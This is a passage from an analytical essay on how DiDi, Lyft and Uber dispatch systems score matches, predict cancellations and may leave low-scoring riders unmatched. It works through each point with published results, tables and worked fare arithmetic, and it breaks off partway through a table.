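The live version of RLW had rules that are not in its formulas. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues mention minor variations for unusual cases, including new drivers and "orders with very long waiting times", but do not describe how those orders were handled. The rule for them may have moved them up the ranking or widened the search for a driver.

This rule suggests that DiDi did not rely on the learned score alone for riders who had waited a long time. But such a rule can help only riders who are still waiting when it takes effect. If it started after five minutes, for example, a rider who gave up after three would not benefit, and that rider's request would never appear among the very long waits.

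### How well did DiDi's system work?

In simulations of three cities over three days, RLW with the adjustable threshold raised the completion rate by 3.6%, 1.6% and 5.5% compared with matching by pickup distance. V1D3 raised it by 3.4%, 1.4% and 4.9%, but the researchers had first added the completion probability to both V1D3 and CVNet. They report that this improved V1D3 but give no figure, so the tests do not show how much the prediction contributes on its own.

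RLW's answer rate rose by 7.1%, 3.5% and 6.3% over distance matching, but its completion rate rose less. Even with cancellation predictions, the share of accepted requests that ended in a trip was therefore lower than under distance matching, by 3.3%, 1.8% and 0.8%. Some of this drop is to be expected, because distance matching keeps pickups short, which discourages cancellations, and a system that finds drivers for more people will include some harder cases. The team describes this as a trade-off between answering more requests and completing more of the answered ones.

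DiDi then tested a limited version of RLW for two weeks in five cities outside China, alternating every three hours with its standard short-sighted matching. These were the changes:

| City | Driver income | Completion rate | Answer rate | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | +1.98% | +0.26% | +0.09% | 4.5 million |
| II | +1.26% | +0.68% | +0.53% | 6.1 million |
| IV | +0.28% | +0.45% | +0.46% | 1.0 million |
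| V | −0.74% | −0.82% | −0.87% | 0.5 million |
| VI | +0.15% | −1.10% | −0.30% | 0.2 million |
| Weighted average | +1.34% | +0.42% | +0.30% | |

The average rose even though riders in the two smallest cities, V and VI, did worse. Those cities supplied only about 5% of the sample, so they hardly affect the average. In City VI, drivers earned slightly more while the completion rate fell by more than 1%, which would count as an improvement under an objective based on income.

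The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, and chance could have affected the results from the two small cities most. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that drivers and requests are so sparse in small cities that short-sighted matching already works well. Predicting cancellations may also have helped less in Cities V and VI because they had the lowest cancellation rates in the study. The team also notes that DiDi had tuned its business rules for the old algorithm and not adjusted them for the new one.

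In late December 2021, DiDi made RLW its main dispatch method in one large international city. A comparison with 36 other cities put the improvement at about 5.3%. That figure is for an undisclosed mix of performance measures, so we can't tell from it how many more riders completed a trip.

### Lyft's advantage formula

Lyft's system, which Azagirre and colleagues describe, puts the cancellation probability *p* into the advantage:

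Δ = r + (1 − p) × (γ<sup>d</sup>V(s′) − V(s))

*r* is defined as the *expected* immediate reward, so it presumably already allows for the chance of losing the fare. If the same $20 trip from an area worth $100 to one worth $90 has a 20% chance of cancellation, the expected fare is $16. With no discounting, the expected change in location value is 0.8 × (−$10) = −$8. The advantage is therefore $8, which is 80% of the $10 the trip would be worth if it were certain to go ahead.

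Lyft's formula assumes that a cancellation leaves the driver as well off as before, so the risk of one can shrink a positive advantage but cannot make it negative. Even with an 80% chance of cancellation, the trip is worth $2, and Lyft would still assign it to a driver whom no other rider needs. DiDi would remove the same pair because its completion probability of 0.2 is below the threshold of 0.3. Under Lyft's formula, a rider who seems likely to cancel loses out when drivers are scarce and other riders score higher.

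Azagirre and colleagues say they leave cancellations and other complications out of their simplified account, so it is unclear how the live system learns from a cancelled match. They also write that when a request arrives, the platform can match it, delay the decision in case a better match appears, or reject it.

Rejection is meant to prevent what economists call a *wild goose chase*. When few drivers are free, the nearest one may be far away. Long pickups then use up drivers' time, which leaves even fewer free. Turning down a distant request can break this cycle, but the request goes unserved. Lyft has not published how often it rejects requests or which ones.

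### Lyft's 2021 experiment

Like DiDi, Lyft alternated between its old and new methods when it tested the system across its cities in 2021. It chose the order at random and reversed it the following week, so that each hour of the week was measured under both methods. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch, so Lyft needed blocks of more than four hours, and it discarded the data from just before and after each change. DiDi's three-hour blocks look short in comparison, which is one more reason to think its measured gains are smaller than the true gains.

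Requests with no driver fell by 13%, the share of all requests that riders cancelled fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. Sébastien Martin, one of the paper's authors, told Kellogg Insight (2023) that the gain came from using drivers better, not from more people using Lyft.

The 13% is a relative change, and Lyft does not give the starting level. If it had previously failed to find a driver for 5% of requests, the new figure would be 4.35%, or 65 fewer failures in every 10,000 requests. The 3% covers cancellations both before and after a driver accepted. Faster matching would reduce the earlier cancellations and better predictions would reduce the later ones, but the total does not separate the two.

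Lyft ran separate tests in its large, dense regions and in smaller, sparser ones, and reports that riders benefited in both. This is more encouraging than DiDi's results in Cities V and VI. However, the published averages do not show how much riders gained in the sparse regions, or whether riders in the outer parts of any region benefited.

### Newer work at Lyft and Uber

Lyft's latest research focuses more on drivers who refuse requests than on riders who cancel, but Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft I* that refusals lead to cancellations. Their model multiplies each match's score by the predicted chance that the driver will accept. A request that no driver accepts scores zero.

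This objective can work against the rider when the platform offers a request to several drivers and gives it to the first who accepts. Suppose a nearby driver would score 1 and has a 50% chance of accepting, while a distant driver would score 0.2 and has a 90% chance.

| | Expected score | Chance that someone accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the nearby driver only | 0.50 | 50% |
| Notify both | 0.41 | 95% |

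Notifying both drivers nearly doubles the rider's chance of getting one, but it lowers the expected score because the distant driver may answer first. A platform that maximised the score in a single round would notify only the nearby driver. The platform can avoid this problem by waiting for all the replies and picking the best, but matching then takes longer.

The companion paper's simulations require each notified driver to bring a minimum benefit, θ, so that the platform keeps some drivers free for better requests. For one driver with score *w* and acceptance probability *p*, the condition is pw ≥ θp, which simplifies to w ≥ θ. The simulated score is 1/(1 + distance), so the highest value tested, θ = 0.5, rules out every driver more than one unit of distance away. A rider with no driver within that distance gets no offer in that round, even if drivers further away would be certain to accept.

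Uber now uses a driver value function for matching in more than 400 cities, according to Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance*. Like DiDi's, it is trained on completed trips and idle time. The post does not mention a completion probability or any penalty for an unserved request. Rider cancellations still fell by 2.2% and driver earnings rose by 0.52% in tests that alternated between the old and new methods. Uber's engineers attribute the drop in cancellations to faster assignments, because more drivers were already where riders needed them.

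Uber, like DiDi, scores trips lower if they end in places where drivers tend to get stuck without work. Uber's engineers call these places "dead-end locations". Uber has not published separate results for riders who want to go there.

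## What do newer dispatch models learn from requests that were never offered to a driver?

DiDi's value-based systems score each driver-request pair and then pass the scores to a separate solver. Since about 2024, the company's researchers have been trying to replace both steps with a single model that takes in a whole batch and outputs the matches directly. They argue that the separate steps have different goals. One model is trained to predict cancellations accurately, a handwritten formula turns its predictions into a score, and the solver maximises the total score. More accurate predictions may therefore not lead to better matches.

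DiDi has tried two ways to teach a model which matches are good. D2SN learns by trial and error in a simulator. GenMatch learns from examples of trips that riders and drivers completed, so it has no examples from requests that no driver saw.

### D2SN learns in a simulator

Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach*, designed D2SN for ten minutes of dispatching in an area of about 30 square kilometres. The agent is the dispatch system, which would normally have to choose from an enormous number of possible actions. D2SN avoids this by deciding in two layers. Each step of the outer layer is a two-second batch. Within the batch, the inner layer repeatedly picks one driver-request pair and removes that driver and rider from the pool.

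Before each pick, D2SN can hold instead, which ends the batch and leaves everyone still in the pool to wait for the next one. A rider may do better to wait a few batches for a driver half a mile away than to take one who is three miles away now. D2SN's hold applies to all the remaining requests, whereas DiDi's later EXHOLD system delays individual pairs.

D2SN learns about cancellations through their effect on its reward, without predicting them separately. If the model holds a request and the simulated rider leaves, it loses the fare it could have earned in a later batch. Its training data consisted of 875 ten-minute recordings from Chinese cities in 2023.

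In the simulator, the model can test pairs that DiDi's live system never offered, but their outcomes are only estimates. The simulator's overall acceptance and completion figures came within 1.5% of the real ones. That does not show whether its estimates are accurate for the kinds of trip that drivers were seldom offered.

The reward counts only served requests. One version is the total of their fares. The other is the negative of their total pickup distance, which, taken literally, is highest when no requests are served. Yue and colleagues also list a high completion rate as a goal, and the trained model achieved one, so the training presumably included something missing from the published reward.

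They tested the pickup-distance version in simulations with roughly equal numbers of requests and drivers. The table gives the completion rate, as a share of all requests, followed by the average pickup distance, presumably in metres:

| Method | Up to 400 drivers | Up to 550 drivers | Up to 800 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian method | 80%, 1,383 | 80%, 1,504 | 83%, 1,319 |
| DiDi's existing hold rule | 79%, 1,284 | 78%, 1,393 | 77%, 1,263 |
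| D2SN | 84%, 1,306 | 87%, 1,429 | 85%, 1,162 |
| D2SN without holding | 80%, 1,390 | 79%, 1,498 | 81%, 1,322 |

D2SN completed more requests than the Hungarian method, and its pickups were 5% to 12% shorter. Without the hold option, it did about as well as the Hungarian method. D2SN also completed many more requests than DiDi's existing hold rule, but its pickups were slightly longer in two of the three tests. This is a reasonable trade, because a method can shorten the average pickup by leaving distant riders unserved.

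The results are less encouraging for riders when drivers are scarce. With two to four requests per driver, D2SN's fare-based version raised driver income by 2% to 4% over the best alternative, but its completion rates of 41% to 46% matched those of a simple greedy method to the nearest percentage point. In one test with 1.5 to 2 requests per driver, it completed 57% of requests, compared with 58% under the best-earning alternative. It still raised income by 4% because it served requests with higher fares.

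### How GenMatch chooses matches

GenMatch, which DiDi has deployed outside China, also picks driver-request pairs one at a time. Liu and colleagues train it with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. They treat the pairs that ended in completed trips as correct answers, and the model learns to reproduce them.

The model has three parts. The *encoder* describes each possible pair of request and driver in the context of the batch. It starts with 285 features of the request, the driver and the pair, such as past behaviour, local supply and demand, and pickup time. It then adds information about the competition, including which other riders could use the same driver and which other drivers could serve the same rider, because a driver ten minutes away may be a poor choice for a rider with five closer options but the best choice for a rider with none.

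The *utility learner* makes three predictions for each pair: whether the driver will accept, whether the rider will then cancel, and whether the driver will cancel after accepting. It combines these with pickup time, platform revenue, an estimate of future value after the trip, and other business measures into a single score. GenMatch learns how to weigh the future-value estimate instead of using a fixed formula. None of the three predictions covers a rider who leaves before a driver accepts.

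The *decoder* adds this score to a second score, which depends on the matches already made and the pairs still available. It picks the pair with the highest total, removes every other pair involving that driver or rider, and scores the rest again. It repeats this until no pairs are left.

GenMatch therefore has no option to hold, and it never ends a batch with a free driver and a waiting rider who could still be paired. A separate system such as EXHOLD could remove a pair beforehand, but Liu and colleagues do not mention one. The order of GenMatch's picks can still leave a rider without a driver. Suppose Driver A can reach Riders 1 and 2, while Driver B can reach only Rider 1. If GenMatch first picks Driver A for Rider 1, Rider 2 gets no driver and Driver B stays idle. The Hungarian method would choose that result only if the score for Driver A and Rider 1 were higher than the combined scores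 for Driver A with Rider 2 and Driver B with Rider 1.

The decoder can learn to avoid this mistake because it receives a summary of the remaining pairs at every step. In simulations, removing that summary lowered the completion rate by 1.1% to 1.6%.

### Requests with no outcome to learn from

For each past batch, training puts the pairs that ended in completed trips in random order. At each step, the model is trained to give the next completed pair a high probability compared with the other pairs still available. Those alternatives include pairs that DiDi never offered, which can't be correct answers.

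DiDi does not know what would have happened to a request that was never offered to a driver if it had been offered. Liu and colleagues therefore train their three predictions only on pairs that DiDi offered to a driver, so a missing outcome does not count as a refusal or a cancellation. In the part of the training that learns to choose matches, however, raising the probability of a completed pair lowers the probability of every alternative, whether a driver refused it or never saw it.

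An imaginary example shows why this matters. Suppose every request has one possible driver, and DiDi's earlier system produced these records:

| | Ordinary trips | Trips to an outlying town |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 100 |
| Offered to a driver | 800 | 10 |
| Completed | 640 | 6 |
| Completed, as a share of offers | 80% | 60% |
| Completed, as a share of requests | 64% | 6% |

If the trips that DiDi never offered resemble those it did, an offer for the outlying town is three-quarters as likely to succeed as an ordinary one. But the part of the model that chooses matches learns to pick completed pairs out of all the candidates, and in those records an ordinary request is more than ten times as likely as one for the town to be the correct answer. Most of that difference reflects the earlier system's choices about what to offer, and the new model would partly copy those choices.

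The three predictions should be closer to the 80% and 60% figures and could correct some of the error. For the outlying town, however, they would be learned from only ten offers. They also feed into a score that training adjusts to favour completed pairs.

Liu and colleagues respond that driver-request pairs DiDi never offered remain among the candidates when GenMatch makes live decisions, and the model can choose them if they resemble completed ones. This is convincing for ordinary trips that got no offer because every driver was busy, since the records contain thousands of similar trips. The argument is weaker for kinds of trip that are seldom completed, because they have few completed examples to resemble.

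When drivers are plentiful, GenMatch keeps picking pairs until none are left, so even a low-scoring rider gets an offer if a suitable driver is free. A later version can then learn from the outcome. The problem is more likely to persist where drivers are scarce and keep going to higher-scoring requests. GenMatch always picks the highest-scoring pair and never offers an unfamiliar one just to see what happens, whereas EXHOLD's method gives a bonus to hold decisions it has little evidence about.

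The training has one advantage for riders with cheap trips, because each completed trip counts as one correct answer, whatever its fare. An $8 trip and a $40 trip have equal weight as examples, although platform revenue is still one of the inputs to the score.

### The older methods fell behind in simulation

Liu and colleagues compared GenMatch with DiDi's production pipeline, which used the Hungarian method as its solver. They also tested D2SN and two value-based systems, V1D3 and the 2022 system RLW. The table gives the change in the answer rate, then in the completion rate, which here is a share of assigned requests:

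| Method | City I | City II | City III |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenMatch | +0.51%, +0.62% | +0.31%, +0.23% | +0.83%, +1.17% |
| D2SN | −0.09%, +0.18% | −0.03%, −0.19% | −0.37%, −0.44% |
| RLW | −0.78%, −0.50% | −0.24%, −0.48% | −0.68%, −0.71% |
| V1D3 | −1.07%, −0.81% | −0.39%, −0.62% | −0.93%, −1.06% |

The two value-based systems did worse than the production pipeline on both measures in every city. These were small markets, with 180 to 550 drivers online per day, and RLW had also done poorly in the smallest cities in its own live tests. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the value-based systems would compare in a very large city.

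Removing GenMatch's training to predict acceptance and later cancellations lowered its completion rate by 2.7% to 3.2%, more than its whole advantage over the production pipeline. Information about why an offer failed evidently helps the model choose the next one, and requests that were never offered to a driver don't provide it.

### What happened in live use

The live test lasted 14 days and alternated every hour between GenMatch and the production pipeline. The paper's abstract speaks of live tests in five cities, but the methods section lists three, with two others used only in simulation. The changes across the live cities were:

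| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Offers sent to drivers | −0.17% |
| Offers accepted | +2.16% |
| Trips completed | +3.84% |
| Rider cancellation rate before acceptance | −9.28% |
| Rider cancellation rate after acceptance | −7.61% |
| Driver cancellation rate after acceptance | −6.99% |

The three cities together normally have about 21,000 completed trips a day, so a 3.84% increase would be roughly 800 more. The share of accepted requests that ended in a trip rose by about 1.6%, whereas in RLW's simulations it was lower than with distance matching.

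Cancellations before acceptance fell the most of the three, even though GenMatch does not predict them. A likely reason is that drivers accepted more of the offers, so fewer riders had to wait through a refusal and another round of matching.

Liu and colleagues say that GenMatch "suppresses broadcasts", or offers to drivers, that are unlikely to succeed. The published decoder cannot leave a pair unused while it is still available, so this need not mean that it turns riders away. The small fall in offers could come from fewer repeat offers for the same request. A request takes four offers if three drivers refuse it before a fourth accepts, but only one if the first driver accepts. The number of riders whose requests were offered to at least one driver could therefore have risen while total offers fell, but the paper does not report that number.

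The total value of completed trips rose by 2.97%, a smaller increase than in the number of trips. If the two averages are comparable, the average fare fell by about 0.8%, so the additional trips tended to be cheaper than usual. This is some evidence that GenMatch did not gain by concentrating on expensive requests. But the additional trips could have been in central areas, where the model had many examples.

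The completion rate improved more at peak times (4.12%) than in quiet periods (3.24%). Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model finds good matches among pairs that DiDi previously never offered. That is plausible, but busy periods also give the model more pairs of the kind DiDi already offered. A direct test would compare the completion rate of pairs the old system would have offered with that of pairs it would not have.

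DiDi got about half the gain in completion rate without GenMatch's new way of choosing matches. When it put GenMatch's three predictions into the old pipeline and kept the handwritten formula and the solver, the completion rate rose by 1.93%, compared with 3.86% for the full model. Pickup times fell by 4.85%, more than the 1.84% drop with the full model.

The exact size of these gains is uncertain because each block lasted only one hour, and most of Lyft's measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch.

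### Other recent systems

Several other systems from 2025 and 2026 also learn more from the outcomes of offers than from riders whose requests were never offered to a driver. DiDi's *ProfiLLM* (Lyu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the older sequence of predictions, scores and solver. It uses a language model to describe groups of riders and drivers with similar habits, and uses those descriptions to help predict acceptance, later cancellation and completion. It does not separately predict cancellation before acceptance, because that happens before the system has assigned a driver.

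The groups are necessary because most riders have few records. In one Brazilian city, 96% of riders appeared in no more than 30 requests over 38 days. The system used 96 group descriptions for about 348,000 riders and drivers, so the habits of similar people can affect an occasional rider's score. In a 14-day live test, the completion rate rose by 0.33% and cancellations before acceptance fell by 0.82%.

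*LLM-ODDR* (Lyu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) has a language model choose the matches, using records of Manhattan taxi trips. Its fairness goal concerns drivers' incomes, not riders who go unserved.

The closest parallel to GenMatch's missing outcomes is in DiDi's newest hold system, *ALIGN-HOLD* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which replaces EXHOLD's handwritten rewards and penalties with a score learned from comparisons. Each comparison pairs a completed match with a failed one, and the model learns to score the completed one higher. It never compares two failures. EXHOLD's example settings gave a rider's cancellation before acceptance a penalty of 0.6 and a driver's failure to respond 0.2, whereas ALIGN-HOLD's comparisons treat both only as worse than a completed trip.

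A request that fails with one driver and succeeds with another within ten minutes provides a comparison between two matches for the same trip. Zhang and colleagues tested one kind of comparison at a time and found this kind the most informative. A request that never leads to a trip can appear only as the worse side of a comparison with another rider's request, such as one that the same driver completed within an hour.

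DiDi tested ALIGN-HOLD against EXHOLD for 28 days in five Brazilian cities and has since adopted ALIGN-HOLD across its Brazilian market. The completion rate rose by 0.57%, and rider cancellations fell by 1.85% before acceptance and 2.07% after it. The share of pairs on hold hardly changed. Compared with EXHOLD, ALIGN-HOLD more often held pairs with long pickups, long waits or a history of low acceptance, and less often held more favourable pairs.

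## When does it pay to leave a rider unmatched?

DiDi's value-based systems and Lyft's system score a match by its advantage, which is the fare plus the driver value at the destination, minus the driver value at the present position. Driver value is what a driver can expect to earn from a position. Under this score, leaving a rider waiting can be better than matching them. For example, two riders are at the same kerb, and the nearest free driver is in a position worth $20, ignoring discounting.

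| | Fare | Value at destination | Value of driver's position | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider A | $30 | $22 | $20 | 30 + 22 − 20 = $32 |
| Rider B | $8 | $9 | $20 | 8 + 9 − 20 = −$3 |

With only one driver, Rider A gets the ride and Rider B is left unmatched. The formula's results for the two riders differ by $35 wherever the driver is, because it subtracts the same position value from both.

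Suppose a second driver is free at the same kerb, also in a position worth $20, and B is the only person who wants a ride. Matching B with this driver scores −$3, and leaving them unmatched scores zero. The published matching rules allow each driver either one request or none, so the highest total is zero and B waits while the driver sits idle. In their paper on V1D3, Tang and colleagues describe the score as the difference between what a driver can expect from taking the order and from staying put, so by that measure the driver is $3 better off staying put.

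If B's fare were $13, the score would be +$2. B would still lose to A, but would get the second driver at once. An extra driver therefore helps a rider who is losing to other riders, but does not directly help one whose score is below zero.

Whether a live system leaves B unmatched depends on how its software handles negative scores. The textbook Hungarian method makes as many pairs as it can, even when a pair's score is negative, so to leave such riders unmatched, engineers have to delete the negative pairs or add dummy partners worth zero. The published formulas do not show what the live systems did. A designer can also force the match by adding a large constant to every score, as Ke and colleagues did. Two of DiDi's later systems, RLW and GenMatch, rarely leave a free driver and a reachable rider unpaired, so under them B would go unmatched mainly because the drivers were assigned to other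 riders.

### Ninety batches later

If the platform matches every two seconds and B gives up after three minutes, B goes through 90 batches. In each one, the choice is again between −$3 and zero. These are the expected fares from both drivers under three versions of events:

| | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform serves A and B | $30 + $22 | $8 + $9 | $69 |
| The platform serves A, and B waits and cancels | $30 + $22 | $20 | $72 |
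| The platform serves A, and B never asks for a ride | $30 + $22 | $20 | $72 |

The last two totals are the same, so the objective that Qin and colleagues set out records no loss when B cancels.

B could still get a ride if the value of the driver's position fell below $17. Lyft's system lowers that value slightly for every four seconds a driver sits idle, according to Azagirre and colleagues. Lyft has not published its settings, but with a discount factor of 0.9 per hour and a learning rate of 0.1, one idle driver would take about 15 hours to bring the value from $20 down to $17, and a hundred idle drivers in the same area would take about nine minutes. Ekbatani and colleagues assume a departure rate for Lyft at which half of all unmatched riders would leave within three and a half minutes.

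The time of day also matters, because DiDi's position values fall to zero at the end of the day. Late in the evening, the driver's position might be worth $4 and B's destination $1. The same $8 trip would then score 8 + 1 − 4 = +$5, and B would get the free driver.

Another approach is to give a waiting request its own value. *Sequential Decision-making for Ride-hailing Fleet Control* (2025) sets out a formulation with one estimated value for an extra vehicle and another for an extra request. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a driver in a position worth only $12 arrives before B cancels. Matching B with that driver would score +$5, so the waiting request is worth $2.50, and a cancellation would count as a $2.50 loss. But this would give the platform no more reason to match B with the driver at the kerb. A match also uses up the request, so the $2.50 is subtracted from that match's score,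 which falls from −$3 to −$5.50. And if no driver in a lower-value position is likely to come, B's request is worth nothing and a cancellation no longer counts as a loss.

### What makes a rider hard to serve?

The next table changes one feature of an ordinary trip at a time. The driver's position is still worth $20, and ten minutes of the driver's time is worth $2.

| | Fare | Value on arrival | Score |
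|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trip | $14 | $14 | +$8 |
| Pickup ten minutes further away | $14 | $12 | +$6 |
| Trip ten minutes shorter | $8 | $16 | +$4 |
| Completion probability of 0.5 | $14 | $14 | +$4 |
| Destination with little work | $14 | $7 | +$1 |
| Distant pickup, destination with little work | $14 | $5 | −$1 |
| Short trip, destination with little work (Rider B) | $8 | $9 | −$3 |

With these numbers, any one of the four problems moves a rider down the ranking, but it takes two to make the score negative. The destination lowers the score the most. B's short trip frees the driver sooner, but that saves only $2, and the fare is $6 lower.

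A low completion probability shrinks a pair's score without changing its sign, so it affects only the pair's ranking unless a rule such as DiDi's pruning threshold removes the pair.

Some of these problems make each other worse because drivers can refuse requests. *Effect of trip attributes on ridehailing driver trip request acceptance* (2024) reports a statistical model in which features of the trip affected acceptance more than drivers' backgrounds or type of employment did. Long pickups deterred drivers more when the trip was short, and drivers were more willing to accept trips of over 45 minutes. A rider who wants a short trip and is far from any driver therefore tends to have both a low score and a low predicted chance of acceptance.

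### Starting from a quiet area

A low driver value hurts riders who want to go to an area, but it raises the score of riders who want to leave. Suppose a driver has just dropped someone at B's destination, where a free driver is worth $9. A rider there wants to make B's trip in reverse, for the same $8. Ignoring the time the trips take, the two scores are:

- into the quiet area: 8 + 9 − 20 = −$3
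- out of the quiet area: 8 + 20 − 9 = +$19

The two riders' scores sum to $16, the total of their fares, because the location values lower one score by $11 and raise the other by the same amount.

The trip scores +$19 only if a driver is already in the area. A driver coming from a position worth $20 would score at most +$8 on the same trip, and less after accounting for the empty drive to the pickup. If the platform rarely accepts trips into the area, few drivers will be there. Azagirre and colleagues describe a related limit at Lyft. Even if Lyft's system learns that drivers are valuable in downtown New York, matching can't bring more of them there unless riders are heading that way.

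A low driver value can also mean that an area has too many drivers. *Idle vehicle repositioning for dynamic ride-sharing* (2020) describes vehicles that get stuck in low-demand areas because few new riders are close enough to reach in time. A rider in such an area may have several cars nearby, while a rider in a remote town may have none, even though a driver in either place could be worth the same $9. The value function does not distinguish between the two places because it measures only a driver's prospects.

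*Ride-Hailing Networks with Strategic Drivers* (Afèche, Liu and Maglaras, 2023) gives one argument for turning riders away even when idle cars are nearby. It models a busy place and a quiet one, with fixed prices, a platform that takes a share of each fare, and drivers who choose where to wait. Drivers in the quiet place may prefer to wait for a paid trip to the busy one rather than drive there empty. The platform can change that by refusing some riders in the quiet place, which makes waiting there less rewarding.

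As a rough example, suppose the quiet place has six requests an hour and drivers will wait up to an hour for one. Up to six drivers will then sit idle there. If the platform accepts only three requests an hour, only three drivers will wait, and the rest will leave for the busy place. The platform gains if the drivers who move bring in more than the three lost trips would have.

In the model, leaving a rider unmatched is worthwhile only when drivers are neither very scarce nor plentiful. It also helps if demand out of the busy place far exceeds demand out of the quiet one, and if most trips run between the two places instead of within them. Such imbalances are common. In Manhattan taxi records, Afèche and colleagues found about ten times as many trips in one direction as in the other on some routes in the morning rush, and the imbalances typically lasted a couple of hours. Leaving riders unmatched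 can lower drivers' earnings, because they spend more time driving empty.

This reverses the effect of the advantage formula, under which an idle driver in a quiet area would take almost any local trip. Afèche and colleagues say that platforms do turn requests away in practice, both directly and by quoting long arrival times, but their paper is theoretical and does not show that any platform does so to move drivers.

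### Can poor service lower an area's value?

Poor service might make an area look like a worse destination, which would worsen service there further, although this is only an inference from how the systems learn.

The effect depends on what riders do after a failed request. If they keep trying, drivers who arrive in the area have little idle time, so the area's value rises and the poor service corrects itself.

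If riders give up on the app, the effect is the opposite. Say a neighbourhood produces ten requests an hour, so a newly arrived driver waits 6 minutes on average for the next one. If half of the riders stop asking, the average wait becomes 12 minutes. At $2 for every ten minutes, the destination is now worth $1.20 less. The ordinary trip to a destination with little work, which scored +$1 in the table above, would now score −$0.20. A platform that leaves out negative pairs would stop sending drivers there even when they had nothing else to do.

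In their conference slides on CVNet, Tang and colleagues present learning from each new policy's results as a strength because the system keeps improving itself. This is probably a strength for total driver income, but trip records do not show how many people would have asked for a ride if the service had been better. Afèche and colleagues, whose taxi data contain only completed trips, similarly expect the true imbalance in demand to be at least as large as the recorded one.

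Lyft's estimate for a location also draws on nearby map squares, with closer squares counting for more. This could weaken the loop, because one neighbourhood's value can't easily drift far from its neighbours'. Drivers could also weaken it by going to the area on their own initiative.

### The case for rationing

If 100 people want a ride and the drivers can carry only 80, at least 20 will go without under any scoring rule. A platform that tries to match everyone may carry fewer than 80 because of the wild goose chase, in which long pickups use up scarce drivers' time. *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2025) gives evidence that this effect matters in real markets.

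Li, Dimakis and Courcoubetis (2025), in *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms*, add riders who give up. In their main example, each square kilometre produces two requests a minute, trips last ten minutes and an unmatched rider waits one minute on average before leaving. With 25 drivers per square kilometre and no limit on pickup distance, their formulas allow the same market to settle into either of these states:

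| | Enough free drivers | Wild goose chase |
|---|---|---|
| Idle drivers per square kilometre | 4 | 0 |
| Average pickup time | 0.5 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Requests served | 100% | 95% |

The number of drivers and the demand are the same in both states. In the bad state, drivers travel to distant pickups during time they would have spent serving the other 5% of riders. Refusing those pickups can therefore get more people a ride.

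A fixed limit on pickup distance does not always remove the bad state, which in this example could persist with limits of 2 km or more. Li and colleagues propose two limits, one for when a new rider appears and one for when a driver becomes free, and adjust both to the supply of drivers. In the model, this leaves only one stable outcome, and in simulations fewer riders gave up. However, the model assumes riders are spread evenly across each region, so no rider is always out of range. In a real city, the same people on the outskirts could be beyond the limit every evening.

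This argument justifies refusing distant pickups, but it doesn't apply to B, who is standing next to the driver. The defence of leaving B is that the $20 represents the total fares other riders will pay if the driver stays, whereas fares will total only $17 if the driver takes B.

The answer can change if we count riders instead of dollars. If other trips cost $10 on average, the driver would carry 2 people by staying and 1.9 by taking B, including B. If they cost $12, the figures are about 1.67 and 1.75, so taking B serves more people. The two choices serve the same number at an average fare of $11. Above that, having the driver stay means fewer trips but more revenue from each one.

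Raising prices is another way to ration rides, and Castillo and colleagues find that it can end a wild goose chase. Any fare above $11 would also give B a positive score. But riders who close the app because of the higher price don't count as unserved, so the number of unserved requests can fall even if no more riders get a ride.

Positioning drivers better can reduce the need to ration. Lyft's 2021 experiment showed that a system that scores some riders low can still serve more riders overall. In B's case, if the platform could quickly guide drivers from B's destination to their next job, a driver there might be worth $13 instead of $9, which would raise B's score to +$1. The 2020 paper on idle vehicles proposes sending them where they cover the most forecast demand for the least driving. That would help drivers leave B's destination, though it would send few of them back there.

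### Incentive, intent and harm

The arithmetic shows that the objective creates an incentive to leave riders like B unmatched, but not that anyone at DiDi or Lyft wanted to abandon them. DiDi's early objection to ignoring short trips and its later special rules for very long waits suggest that DiDi wanted to avoid this.

An incentive to leave some riders unmatched does not prove harm, because scores below zero could be rare in practice, or drivers from less valuable positions could usually arrive before the rider gives up. To show harm, a study would need to compare service rates by fare, destination and pickup area. Even a clear gap would not prove that learned values caused it, because matching purely by pickup distance also leaves remote riders waiting when drivers are scarce.

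### Riders who never come back

DiDi's calculation covers 24 hours, so it leaves out any later loss from a rider who deletes the app. A longer horizon could change the decision about B.

Suppose B makes this trip home once a week and also takes a weekly morning trip into the centre, which scores +$9. Together the two trips are worth 9 − 3 = $6 a week, or $300 over 50 weeks. Taking B home tonight costs $3, which is worth paying if a failed request would raise the chance of B leaving for the year by more than 1 percentage point.

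A longer horizon gives the platform a reason to keep a rider only if the rider's other trips are profitable. If B took only the trip home, each ride would cost the platform $3 on this measure, and the platform's total would rise if B left for good.

Lyft's engineers do consider lost customers. Azagirre and colleagues warn that high prices can drive riders to competitors and that slow matching may make them look for alternatives. *Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism for Ridesharing Platforms* (2021) describes one of Lyft's most important measures of revenue, which leaves out surge-style markups, partly because extreme markups can raise revenue in the short run but seem to drive riders away later. However, the measure adds up the fares of the requests Lyft served, so B's cancelled request would still count as zero.

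## What evidence shows which riders and areas go unserved?

The formulas can leave a rider waiting if, like B, their match scores below zero. Measuring how often this happens, and to whom, requires service rates for different groups of riders. Published papers calculate service rates in different ways, and some leave out requests that never got a driver.

### What a completion rate is a share of

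DiDi's 2020 and 2022 papers both report answered requests as a share of all requests. Qin and colleagues (2020) count a request as answered once the platform assigns it to a driver, while Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues (2022) count it only when a driver accepts it. Lyft's figure for requests with no driver is also a share of all requests. The 2022 DiDi paper uses "success rate" for completed trips as a share of dispatches.

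DiDi's GenMatch paper calculates its rates from a smaller set of requests, which excludes any that the system never offered to a driver. Liu and colleagues define the answer rate as the share of *dispatched* requests that drivers accept, and the completion rate as the share of *assigned* requests that end in a trip.

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 requests, and its engineers then decide to stop assigning the 100 that are least likely to end in a trip:

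| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
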